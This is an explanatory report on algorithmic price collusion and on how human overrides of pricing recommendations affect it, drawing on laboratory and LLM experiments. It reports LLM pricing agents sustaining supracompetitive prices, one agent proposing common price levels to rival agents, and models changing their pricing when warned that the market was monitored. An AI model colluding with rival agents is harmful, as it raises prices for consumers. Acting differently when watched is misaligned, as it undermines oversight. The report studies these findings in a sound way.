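# Human oversight and coordination among AI advisers: evidence from mixed human-algorithm markets

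## How pricing algorithms coordinate, and where people enter

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices, or to recommend prices to the people who set them. Airlines and hotels have used it for decades, and online retailers adopted it later. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of Amazon's 1,600 top products in 2015. When several competitors use such software, their prices can settle above the level that competition would normally produce, without any agreement between the firms. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose by 28 percent in local markets with two stations once both had adopted pricing software, while prices did not change where a station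 had no local rival.

Most research on how pricing algorithms coordinate leaves people out of the market, but many firms use advisory algorithms, which recommend a price that a person can accept or replace. Whether that person breaks up the coordination, leaves it unchanged or strengthens it depends on what keeps prices high and on what the person can change.

### Price competition in a single round

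The usual model of price competition goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A few sellers set their prices at the same time, and customers then choose where to buy. If the products are identical, all customers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. If the products differ a little, some customers stay with a slightly more expensive seller, so undercutting stops at a price somewhat above that cost. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. The equilibrium price is called the competitive price, and any price above it is supracompetitive.

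The monopoly price is the price a single owner of all the products would choose. It is higher than the price independent sellers would set because cutting one product's price raises its sales partly at the expense of the others. Independent sellers ignore that loss because it falls on their rivals, but a single owner would bear it.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, chose numbers for this model that many later simulations have kept, and Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, works out the two prices step by step. There are two sellers, and a unit costs each of them c = 1. Let s be the share of all potential customers who buy from one seller, and let μ = 0.25 measure how different the products are in customers' eyes. The competitive price then solves

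p = c + μ / (1 − s),

and the monopoly price solves

p = c + μ / (1 − 2s),

where 2s appears because the common owner counts the customers of both products. The solutions are about 1.47 and 1.92. Each seller earns roughly half as much again at the monopoly price as at the competitive one. In a single round, however, the monopoly price is out of reach, because whichever seller undercuts it does better still.

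### Why repetition can hold prices up

Real sellers compete against the same rivals again and again. In such a repeated game, a seller can base today's price on what the others charged yesterday. The simplest strategy of this kind is "grim trigger", in which a seller charges the high price as long as everyone has done so, but switches to the competitive price forever once anyone undercuts it.

Write C for a seller's profit per round at the high price, D for its profit in the round in which it undercuts, and N for its profit at the competitive price. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Undercutting brings a single gain of D − C and then costs C − N in every later round. The high price therefore holds if

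D − C ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (C − N).

In words, the gain from undercutting once must not exceed the discounted sum of the later losses. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) express this condition as a minimum level of patience, δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N), and prove that in a market of two sellers this minimum rises with the price the sellers are trying to hold.

In the four-seller market in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each seller earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three hold earns 0.34 in that round. If the market then stays at the competitive price, the seller gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round. The cut therefore doesn't pay if δ, the weight the seller gives next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 0.14 / 0.26, or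 about 0.54. (A slightly smaller cut pays a little better and raises the threshold a little.) Sustaining the monopoly price takes little patience in this model, since a firm that changes its prices daily would have to value tomorrow's profit at barely half of today's before undercutting became attractive.

Keppo and colleagues show that if rivals detect an undercut only with probability ρ, the δ required to sustain high prices becomes (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]. With Lee's profits and a detection rate of one half, it rises from 0.54 to 0.70. This is one reason software that continuously reads rivals' prices could make high prices easier to sustain.

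Punishment for undercutting need not be permanent. A period of low prices, called a punishment phase, is enough if it costs the offender more than the undercut earned. Supracompetitive prices sustained by expected retaliation, without agreement or communication, are the textbook case of tacit collusion. If sellers are patient enough, however, a wide range of prices can be equilibria of the repeated game, including the competitive price. The condition above therefore identifies which prices could last but not which one a given set of sellers will reach, so economists have turned to experiments to study that question.

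### Self-learning algorithms

The standard demonstration is by Calvano and colleagues. They gave each of two sellers a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from every price in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so with fifteen possible prices the table had 3,375 entries. The programs began by pricing at random, updated their tables after each round, and experimented less over time. They had no information about the market, no instruction to cooperate and no way to send each other messages.

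Across the settings the researchers tried, the programs ended up with 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought over competition. After an undercut, prices stayed low for a limited time and then gradually returned to their old level. Two checks tie this behaviour to the theory. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they could not punish an undercut, most of the extra profit disappeared. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the programs' share of the extra profit fell from more than 80 percent to 16 percent.

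At the midpoint of the settings, learning took 850,000 rounds on average, which is longer than any shop could wait. Other learning methods often fail to produce high prices at all. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) prove that a broad class of simple learning algorithms converges to the competitive price or one immediately next to it. In their simulations, high prices persisted only when a small number of sellers all ran the same version of one of two algorithms, one of which was Q-learning, and disappeared when sellers used different methods.

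### Language models as price-setters

Large language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, set prices for both sellers in the Calvano market for 300 rounds. Each round, each seller's model received up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the round before, then returned a price and new notes. The researchers instructed the models to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

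The researchers compared two prompt wordings. One ended with an instruction to avoid actions that undermine profitability, the other with a reminder that pricing below the competitor typically increases sales volume. Over 21 runs each, both led to prices above the competitive level, and the profitability wording brought profits close to the monopoly level. When the experiment was repeated in February 2026 with the profitability wording and a much newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, well above the competitive price of 1.47.

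To examine why the models do not undercut each other, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set prices again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, a real but small effect compared with the gap of about 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices. The models also tended to follow a rival's price down or up in the next round, as a scheme of punishments and rewards would require. Under the profitability wording, a rival's cut of one unit was associated with a cut of 0.10 in the next round, compared with 0.02 under the other wording. The evidence that these models set high prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a threat of punishment keeps those prices high.

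Later experiments have mostly tested how widely the result holds, and the answer varies with the model. Lee ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies, set to minimum reasoning. Markets made up only of Claude models captured 79 percent of the extra monopoly profit, Gemini markets 72 percent, DeepSeek markets 24 percent and GPT markets none. As a group, mixed markets were not significantly more or less collusive than single-model ones, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than the single-model average.

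Differences in goals and information seem to matter more. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, two patient DeepSeek sellers priced 22 percent above the competitive level. The excess fell to 10 percent when one was instructed to consider only the present round, and to 7 percent when one had no access to its rival's past prices. Three sellers priced even higher than two, but the excess was 11 percent with four sellers and 3 percent with five. These last two figures understate the excess because they are measured against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. Lee puts the competitive price for four sellers with the same demand at 1.33, which would make the four-seller excess about 23 percent.

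The information a model receives may be the most important design choice. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that models that set a price every round from the raw record, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high even when the products were identical and the cheapest seller took every customer. Models that worked from summaries of their own results and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds drifted down towards the competitive price. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw record with summaries had larger effects than any other single change to the design.

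In all these experiments, sellers can influence one another only through prices. When models can write to each other, they may coordinate explicitly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common price levels to rival agents.

### High prices with and without collusion

Collusion is only one possible cause of high prices. Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using the term only for prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. They point to an earlier simulation in which algorithms with no memory and no concern for the future kept prices even higher than far-sighted ones did. Those algorithms could not have been deterring each other from cutting prices. Their prices stayed high because they had failed to find a better strategy.

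*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) shows how that can happen. In its model, each seller estimates demand from its own prices and sales and ignores its rivals. If the sellers experiment too little, their prices settle at levels that depend on chance, sometimes near the competitive price and sometimes near the collusive one. If they keep experimenting, prices converge to the competitive level. No seller punishes another in either case. In the GPT markets in Lee's study, by contrast, prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so customers stayed away and the sellers gained nothing from the higher prices.

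Some economists think the distinction is overdrawn. Abada and colleagues, quoted in Bichler and colleagues' study of learning algorithms, argue that high prices hurt consumers whatever the cause. That is hard to dispute as a claim about harm, but the cause matters a great deal for human control. Suppose a manager ignores the software and cuts the price. If the threat of punishment was holding prices up, the rivals' algorithms cut theirs too, the manager's profit falls, and accepting the software's recommendations starts to look wise. If prices were high only because the programs had stopped experimenting, the same cut can bring the manager a lasting gain and start a general decline in prices.

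### Four places for a person

People can enter such a market in four ways, and each acts on a different part of the condition for sustaining high prices.

- **Overriding each recommendation.** An override is a person's choice of an action other than the one the algorithm recommends. The person sees a proposed price every round and can replace it. An override can be an undercut, but it can also be a refusal to carry out a punishment, which makes undercutting cheaper for everyone else. Software vendors already offer designs of this type: Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues mention commerce agents that prepare price changes for an operator to approve.
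- **Choosing a rule in advance.** The person picks the algorithm, its instructions or its data, and then leaves it alone. Under full delegation the algorithm's choice takes effect and nobody can change it during play. The two wordings in the GPT-4 experiment show how much a decision before the first round can settle, even when the person who makes it has no thought of collusion.
- **Competing by hand.** In a mixed market algorithms set some of the prices and people set others. A person who competes against an algorithm has no recommendation to refuse. What counts is whether that person undercuts, retaliates, or learns to follow the algorithm's high price.
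- **Supervising from outside the market.** A regulator, an auditor or the operator of a trading platform sets no price, but can change what sellers earn, what they know or how many of them there are.

Garra's experiment offers early evidence of what outside supervision can do. DeepSeek models given the profitability wording priced at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. A warning in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24. Profit deductions that grew with persistent overcharging lowered it to 0.08, although nobody had told the models about the formula. Adding a third seller that priced randomly around the old competitive level pushed the models' prices below the competitive price for the three-seller market. Changing the payoffs or the number of sellers lowered prices more than the warning did, though with seven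 runs per condition the effect sizes are rough. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) covers supervision more broadly, matching the measures that societies use against human cartels with possible interventions for groups of AI agents.

### Curbing and amplifying, against two benchmarks

People curb or amplify coordination only relative to some other market. The two natural benchmarks are a fully automated market, where algorithms set every price and nobody intervenes, and a human-only market, where people set every price without an algorithm. A human role curbs coordination relative to a benchmark if prices end up lower than in that benchmark, and amplifies it if they end up higher.

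Choosing a different benchmark can reverse the conclusion. Two hypothetical ferry routes each have two competing operators, a competitive fare of 10 and a monopoly fare of 20. On both, managers receive a recommended fare and may override it.

| Who sets the fares | Average fare, northern route | Average fare, southern route |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms alone | 18 | 11 |
| People alone | 12 | 16 |
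| People with recommendations | 15 | 14 |

On the northern route, the software is good at sustaining high fares and the managers are not. The managers charged 12 before they had the software. The fully automated fare is 18, and giving the managers the last word lowers it to 15. The combination therefore curbs coordination relative to the fully automated market but amplifies it relative to the human-only market. On the southern route, the software tends towards competitive fares and the managers have long charged high ones, so the combination amplifies coordination relative to automation and curbs it relative to people alone.

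An authority considering whether to require human approval in a market already run by algorithms needs the fully automated benchmark. One deciding whether to allow advisory software into a market where people still set the prices needs the human-only benchmark. Neither comparison measures how competitive the result is. The northern fare of 15 counts as a curb against the fully automated benchmark, but it is still halfway between the competitive and monopoly fares.

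## Overriding a collusive algorithm one price at a time

In principle, a manager who can replace every recommended price has complete control over what the firm charges. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested how people use that control. They offered participants in a laboratory market an algorithm that always holds the monopoly price against a copy of itself, and they let some participants override it in any round. By the end, prices were lower than in a human-only market. Earlier experiments, including Hunold and Werner's on price recommendations and Werner's on assigned algorithms, had found that algorithms can raise prices in markets with human participants, but participants in those experiments could not choose whether to use the algorithm.

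### The market and the algorithm's rule

Each market had two sellers of an identical product that cost nothing to make. In every round, sixty computerized customers each wanted one unit, would pay at most 4 for it, and bought from the cheaper seller. Sellers with equal prices got thirty customers each. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5, so 4 was the monopoly price and a seller charging 5 sold nothing.

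In a single round, common prices of 0, 1 and 2 are all Nash equilibria. At 2, for example, each seller earns 2 × 30 = 60, and a seller that cuts to 1 wins all sixty customers but still earns only 60. At 3, each seller earns 90 but could earn 120 by cutting to 2, so 3 is not an equilibrium. Prices of 3 and 4 are therefore supracompetitive.

Participants played five repeated games. After each round, the game had a 95 percent chance of continuing. This probability takes the place of the discount factor δ, since a profit in the next round counts only if that round is played. Between games, the researchers formed new pairs at random within groups of ten.

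The 300 participants were split evenly between three versions of the experiment:

- **No algorithm.** Participants set every price themselves.
- **Full delegation.** At the start of each repeated game, participants chose whether to hand all their prices in that game to the algorithm.
- **Recommendations with override.** At the start of each repeated game, participants chose whether to receive the algorithm's recommendations. The recommended price then appeared already filled in on the screen, and the participant could confirm it or type another at no cost.

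Every participant who used the algorithm had the same one, a Q-learning program that was trained in simulations and did not change during the experiment. It opens at 4, then sets its price based only on both sellers' prices in the previous round. If both charged 4 or both charged 1, it charges 4. Otherwise it charges 1. Game theorists call this strategy "win-stay, lose-shift".

To see why cooperating with this rule pays, suppose that the rival uses the algorithm and that both sellers are at 4. A seller who stays there earns 120 in this round and 120 in the next. A seller who cuts to 3 wins every customer and earns 180, after which the rival's algorithm drops to 1. The seller's best reply is to charge 1 as well, which brings 30 and returns the algorithm to 4 in the round after. From then on the two paths are the same, so staying at 4 is at least as good if

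120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ,

which gives δ ≥ 2/3. At the experiment's value of 0.95, staying is worth 234 over the two rounds and undercutting 208.5. A threat to charge 0 forever would have worked with a δ of only 1/3, but the one-round punishment was still more than sufficient here.

Participants played 15 practice rounds against the algorithm, and the instructions explained that it aimed to maximize their profit over the whole game. They also saw average earnings from Werner's earlier experiment. Sellers earned 2,120 each when both used the algorithm and 1,313 each when neither did. When only one seller used it, that seller earned 1,190 and the other 1,577. These figures showed that sellers earned more when both used the algorithm, but that a seller who adopted it alone could end up worse off than if neither had. The researchers expected higher prices in both versions with an algorithm than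 in the version without one.

### Adoption and prices

Most participants adopted the algorithm, especially when they could overrule it. With recommendations, 86 percent adopted it in the first game and 77 percent in the fifth. With full delegation, adoption fell from 70 to 47 percent. Across all games and both versions, the rate ranged from 45 to 86 percent. With recommendations, adopting the algorithm meant only choosing to see its prices, and many who did went on to reject them.

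The market price below is the lower of the two sellers' prices, which is what customers paid. The last column weights each of the five games equally.

| | First game | Fifth game | All five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 | 2.95 |
| Full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 | 2.79 |
| Recommendations with override | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.40 |

People without an algorithm learned to collude, and their prices rose from game to game. Prices under full delegation were the highest at first, but that lead then shrank. Prices with recommendations were the lowest of the three in both the first game and the last.

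Over all five games, recommendations lowered the price by 0.55, whereas full delegation did not differ significantly from having no algorithm. Delegation lowered prices only in the later games, although the paper's abstract describes prices as lower in both versions with an algorithm. Even in the later games the evidence is weak. In the fifth, the delegation price was 0.40 below the human-only price, a difference that is significant in a regression but not in a rank test comparing the ten separate groups in each version (p = 0.11). The evidence for recommendations is stronger. They lowered the price by 0.90 in the fifth game, which is significant in both tests, although over all five games the rank test result is again weaker (p = 0.08) than the regression result.

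Recommendations that people could override therefore reduced coordination relative to both benchmarks. By the fifth game the price was 2.22, well below the price in the human-only market and far below the 4 that two algorithms charge when nobody intervenes. It was also only slightly above the highest price that can be an equilibrium in a single round.

### When both sellers took the advice

The effect of the override is easiest to see in markets where both sellers had adopted the algorithm. Under full delegation, the price in these markets was 4 in every round, because both copies start at 4 and stay there. With override, the average price was about 2.5, and each seller's profit was 69 per round instead of 120. Differences between the people who adopted can explain little of this gap, because two copies of the algorithm charge 4 whoever owns them, and more than four in five participants chose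 to receive recommendations.

In the first game, the opening price with recommendations was 0.92 higher than in the human-only market. In both versions with an algorithm, the price then fell by 0.5 to 1 between the first and second rounds, which did not happen in the human-only market.

The algorithm's rule helps explain why prices stayed down. Suppose sellers A and B both receive recommendations, A undercuts in the first round, and B overrides the punishment that follows.

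| Round | Recommended to both | A charges | B charges | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |

In round 2 the algorithm recommends 1 to both sellers, because the round 1 prices were 3 and 4. A accepts. B lost every customer in round 1 and may want to encourage A to return to the high price, so B charges 4 again. Because the round 2 prices, 1 and 4, also differ, the algorithm recommends 1 again in round 3. It goes back to recommending 4 only after both sellers have charged 1 in that round.

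If B had accepted the low price in round 2, both sellers could have returned to a price of 4 in round 3. B would have earned 270 over the four rounds instead of 150, and A 450 instead of 390. B's attempt at reconciliation therefore lowered both sellers' earnings. It also weakened the punishment A was due in round 2, when A earned 60 instead of 30.

No single seller can end a punishment phase under this rule, but either can prolong it. If two sellers each override a recommendation of 1 a third of the time, independently of each other, both accept it in only 4/9 of rounds. The phase then lasts 2.25 rounds on average, compared with one round if everyone complies. (This ignores the occasional case in which both jump to 4 in the same round, which also restores the high recommendation.)

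Depending on the game, participants charged more than recommended 32 to 43 percent of the time when the algorithm recommended a price of 1, and they accepted 50 to 79 percent of its recommendations to charge 4. Punishment phases lasted 1.91 rounds on average, with an average of 1.68 where both sellers had adopted the algorithm and 3.06 where only one had. They averaged 1.25 rounds in the mixed markets under full delegation, where the algorithm's owner could not interfere.

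The distribution behind these averages is very uneven. In markets where both sellers received recommendations, the median punishment lasted one round, as the rule prescribes, but the longest lasted 39. Long punishments in a minority of markets therefore cannot fully explain low prices.

Much of the rest arose when a punishment ended. After their first punishment phase, participants rejected the first recommendation to return to 4 in 63 percent of cases. If two sellers each independently accept such a recommendation 37 percent of the time, both return to 4 only about one time in seven. Any other outcome brings back the recommendation of 1, unless both sellers charge 1.

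A seller who wants to profit from undercutting a price of 4 should charge 3, but participants who went below a recommended 4 cut the price by 2.21 on average, to about 1.8. Those who went above a recommended 1 raised it by 1.66, to about 2.7. Many overrides thus led to the middle of the price range, which the algorithm's rule does not accommodate. Two people who settle on 3 earn 90 each, which is well above the competitive level and can be sustained in a repeated game, but the algorithm still recommends 1 to both of them in the next round.

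### Aversion to the algorithm or doubt about the rival

Normann and colleagues interpret the overrides as a form of algorithm aversion. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. After watching the algorithm perform, participants became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

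Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) later found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test. Participants could use a model whose forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change its forecasts, 32 percent chose it, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 percent when they could change half of the forecasts by any amount.

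In a second study with 816 people, about 70 percent chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by 10, 5 or only 2 percentiles, compared with 47 percent when they could not adjust them at all.

The pricing experiment reproduces this effect on adoption. Over all five games, 83 percent of participants adopted the algorithm when they could override it and 53 percent when they could not. But the effect on performance was very different. In the forecasting studies, people who could adjust the model predicted better and earned more, because they used the model more and changed its forecasts only a little. Those allowed to adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by about 5 on average, which is small next to the model's own error, and a forecast does not change a student's test result. In the pricing game, moving one unit away from 4 can take every customer from the rival,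 and it changes the next recommendation for both sellers.

According to Normann and colleagues, participants accepted the algorithm in principle but rejected individual recommendations that looked costly. This is plausible, since a seller who charges the recommended 4 and loses the whole market to the other seller's lower price may well blame the advice. But the experiment did not measure why people overrode recommendations, and a seller can also reject one because they don't trust the other seller.

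Participants' beliefs show that a rival who could override the algorithm was hard to predict. After each game, participants estimated the probability that their rival had used the algorithm. Under full delegation, the average estimate was 81 percent when the rival had used it and 38 percent when the rival had not. With recommendations, the estimates were 59 and 46 percent, so participants could barely tell the two cases apart. Even a participant who was certain that the rival was receiving recommendations could not have known whether the rival would follow the next one.

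Whether such doubt justifies an override depends on how the rival is likely to deviate. Suppose a seller expects the rival to accept a recommended 4 with probability q and to charge 3 otherwise, and expects both to accept the following recommendation. Compared with charging 3, charging 4 then changes the seller's expected profit over the two rounds by

q(90δ − 60) − 90(1 − q).

With δ at 0.95, this is positive only if q is above 78 percent. If the rival deviates to 2 instead, the best alternative at the threshold is to charge 2, and accepting 4 is more profitable if q exceeds 41 percent. The observed acceptance rates of 50 to 79 percent lie mostly between these two thresholds. Since participants who rejected a 4 charged less than 2 on average, the lower threshold is probably closer to what they faced. Some of the overrides could then have been sensible caution about the rival, but many participants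 would have earned more by accepting.

### Undercutting rivals who had delegated

Under full delegation, the pressure toward low prices came instead from participants who set their own prices, because those who delegated could not override the algorithm. In this version, 127 of 250 markets had one seller of each kind.

Some participants who priced by hand began a game by testing whether their rival was using the algorithm. In 44 of the 127 mixed markets, the human seller then undercut in a regular cycle. The seller charged 3 against the algorithm's 4, matched its punishment price of 1 in the next round so that the algorithm would return to 4, and undercut again.

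The human seller earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds of the cycle, an average of 105, but would earn 120 per round by staying at 4. The rival who delegated earns 0 and 30, an average of 15. Undercutting in this way therefore costs the human seller 15 per round and the rival 105. In practice, participants who had delegated earned 21 per round when they faced such a cycle, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. Only 27 percent of the human sellers in mixed markets cooperated with the algorithm throughout.

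Normann and colleagues argue that these losses put people off delegating again. In the first game, 59 percent of the participants who had delegated and met a human seller earned less than the average in markets where neither seller had delegated. Across all five games, though, delegation was the better choice whatever the rival did. Against a rival who had delegated, participants earned 120 per round by delegating and 95 by pricing by hand. Against a rival who priced by hand, they earned 57 by delegating and 50 by pricing by hand. Adoption still fell, perhaps because participants saw on their screens a rival earning far more than they did.

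Markets in which neither seller had delegated also had low profits, although they worked the same way as the human-only market. In the first game their price was 0.88 lower, but there were only four such markets, so the figure means little by itself. Profits stayed low in later games. People who decline to delegate may already be more competitive. A price cut intended to test for an algorithm also looks like aggression to a human rival, and participants who had been through a cycle of undercutting may have become less willing to cooperate.

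The motive for the cycles is disputed. Normann and colleagues attribute them to a wish to outperform the other participant. They consider short-sightedness or confusion unlikely because people had practised against the algorithm, seen its past results and been told what it was for.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, give reason to doubt that inference. Their participants played repeated games against a computer program, so there was no human opponent to beat. The program used grim trigger, under which a single defection ends cooperation for good. Participants knew this and saw the program's next move before making their own. The best policy was to cooperate in every round if the probability of another round was above one half, and to defect in every round if it was below.

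Only 2 percent of 100 students, 1 percent of 149 online workers and 3 percent of another 101 students, who played longer games, followed that optimal policy every time. Some participants cooperated at first and then defected in what they guessed was the last round. In the first two groups, more than half returned to cooperation at least once after defecting, which can never be profitable against this program. If people give up earnings this often with no rival to beat, undercutting an algorithm at a loss is weak evidence of spite.

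However, the pattern in the pricing experiment is more orderly than these errors. A participant who alternates between 3 and 1 has understood that a price of 1 brings the algorithm back to 4, which a confused person would be unlikely to discover. Such a participant may have missed that 180 and 30 average less than 120. The available evidence cannot distinguish this mistake from a desire to earn more than the algorithm. Repeating the experiment with an algorithm whose profits go to nobody would help distinguish them.

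Participants in the pricing experiment may also have found it more acceptable to undercut an algorithm than to undercut a person directly, even though the algorithm's losses fell on another participant. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, each of whom played one of two games once, against either a person or an AI agent. The Americans cooperated less with the AI agent than with people, and they felt bad about exploiting a person but not about exploiting a machine. The Japanese participants treated both alike. If undercutting an algorithm did feel more acceptable, the pricing experiment could produce fewer cycles in Japan than it did in Germany.

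### How far the result travels

The participants came to laboratories in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, were about 24 years old on average, and mostly had a school-leaving certificate as their highest qualification. Professionals who set prices every day have far more practice than five games can provide, and might learn to wait out a one-round punishment. Age and general experience alone do not seem to help, since the online workers in the study by Duffy and colleagues were about 40 on average and strayed further from the best policy than the students did.

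Overriding was also easy, since sellers only had to type one number and did not have to justify it. Where refusing a recommendation takes more time or effort, as with some rental software, people will probably override less often, and the outcome could move towards that of full delegation. In this experiment, full delegation would have meant a price of 4 whenever both sellers used the algorithm.

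The algorithm itself is a more serious limitation. Normann and colleagues argue that other collusive algorithms would face similar problems, because people also deviate against the much harsher grim trigger. This is a good argument about undercutting, but it does not cover the long punishment phases, which arose because the rule returns to 4 only after both sellers have charged the same price, either 1 or 4. A rule that recommended 1 for exactly one round and then 4, whatever the sellers charged in that round, could not get stuck in this way. A software vendor that saw customers rejecting its recommendations would have good reason to look for such a rule, whereas the algorithm in the experiment had learned only from playing other algorithms and stayed fixed.

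Better explanations might have had a similar effect. The instructions said that the algorithm used the previous round's prices but did not state the rule, so participants had to learn from practice that a shared price of 1 led back to 4. A short note next to the recommendation could have told them that the low price was a step towards recovery. In a real market, such a note would make the software better at sustaining collusion.

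Overrides would probably disrupt the algorithm's coordination more in markets with more than two sellers. Even at the highest acceptance rate in the experiment, 79 percent, two sellers acting independently would both accept a recommended price of 4 in 62 percent of cases, and four sellers would all accept it in only 39 percent. It is harder to predict how prices would compare with those in a human-only market. Pairs of people reached an average price of 3.12 by the fifth game, which left room for recommendations to lower it. Larger groups would probably find it harder to keep prices up without recommendations. If prices were already competitive, recommendations with override could not lower them much and might raise them.

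Participants also knew how profitable the algorithm could be when both sellers used it. Normann and colleagues call their setting a lower bound on the danger from such algorithms, because firms should adopt an algorithm more readily if they believe it is collusive and profitable. Since participants already had this information, the same reasoning suggests an upper bound, at least for adoption. Elsewhere the researchers claim, more convincingly, that the design gave collusion every opportunity to succeed. How this knowledge affected acceptance is less clear, because the same earnings figures also showed how much a seller could lose by being the only one to rely on the algorithm.

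The competitive effect seems to depend on the freedom to change prices during play. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants designed a pricing rule in advance and could not change it for 50 rounds. Most of the features the researchers borrowed from commercial pricing tools, such as warnings about price wars, raised prices.

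## When rivals receive the same recommendation

Sellers who never communicate can still coordinate if they receive the same advice and know that they do. If all of them are advised to charge 10, each has a reason to expect the others to do so, and that may be enough to make charging 10 worthwhile. Shops on an online marketplace that suggests prices are in this position, and so are landlords who use the same rent-setting software, such as RealPage's. They can all refuse the advice, so its effect depends on when they choose to follow it.

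### When following advice makes sense

Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, explain the theory with the example of two drivers who approach a crossing and cannot see each other. Each would rather drive than wait, but if both drive they crash. A light that shows green to one and red to the other solves the problem. A driver who sees red does better to stop because they expect the other to drive, and a driver who sees green does better to drive because they expect the other to stop.

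Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A device draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from a recommendation while the others follow theirs. For two players, let μ(a, b) be the probability that the device recommends a to the first player and b to the second, and let u(a, b) be the first player's payoff. Then for every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

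Σ_b μ(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

and the same condition must hold for the second player. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the device draws the two players' actions independently.

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested whether people follow such advice. Their 192 participants played a game in which two players each choose to press or yield. If both yield, each earns 7. If only one presses, that player earns 9 and the other 3. If both press, they earn nothing. Without advice, the symmetric equilibrium is for each player to press 40 percent of the time and earn 5.4 on average. Participants played 20 rounds without advice and 20 with private recommendations, against changing opponents. Each participant saw one of four types of advice and knew the probabilities behind it.

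| Type of advice | What the device recommended | Payoff if both always follow | Recommendations followed | Expected if players ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Both yield, or either one presses, a third of the time each | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| Coin toss | One presses and the other yields | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | One presses (80%) or both press (20%) | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| Very good | Both yield (80%) or one presses (20%) | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

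The first three are correlated equilibria, but "very good" advice is not. A player advised to yield knows that the other player probably received the same advice, and can earn 9 instead of 7 by pressing. Participants recognized this and followed only 51 percent of these recommendations in the last five rounds. They also made little use of the bad advice, although following it is an equilibrium. Advice clearly influenced people only when following it was in their interest and the expected payoff was higher than without advice.

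Even good advice hardly raised earnings. Participants earned 5.44 per round with it, compared with 5.39 across all the rounds without advice. The gain was small because, although participants accepted almost three in four recommendations, both players followed theirs in only 53 percent of pairs, leaving the rest uncoordinated.

A recommendation to charge the monopoly price in a single round fails for the same reason as the "very good" advice, because each seller can gain by undercutting. Anufriev and colleagues make the general point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Self-interested players will therefore not follow any device's recommendation to cooperate in that game. This is easy to overlook. When participants in their experiment designed advice for perfectly rational robots, only 37 percent found the best solution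 to the prisoner's dilemma within five attempts, and many gave too much weight to cooperation.

Pricing software can avoid this problem by recommending a full strategy, with high prices while everyone complies and low prices after someone undercuts. Sellers who cannot talk to each other have to guess which high price to aim for, how to respond to an undercut and when to forgive it. A shared recommendation can remove this guesswork.

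### Recommended retail prices

Companies recommended prices to competing sellers long before algorithms did. In the Netherlands, oil companies announce suggested prices for petrol stations. Faber and Janssen, in *On the effects of suggested prices in gasoline markets*, found that these suggestions help explain changes in retail prices even after accounting for the spot-market price of petrol. They conclude that the suggestions coordinate competing stations, because stations respond to information in them that is unrelated to costs. This is plausible but not certain, since news about demand could move both suggested and retail prices.

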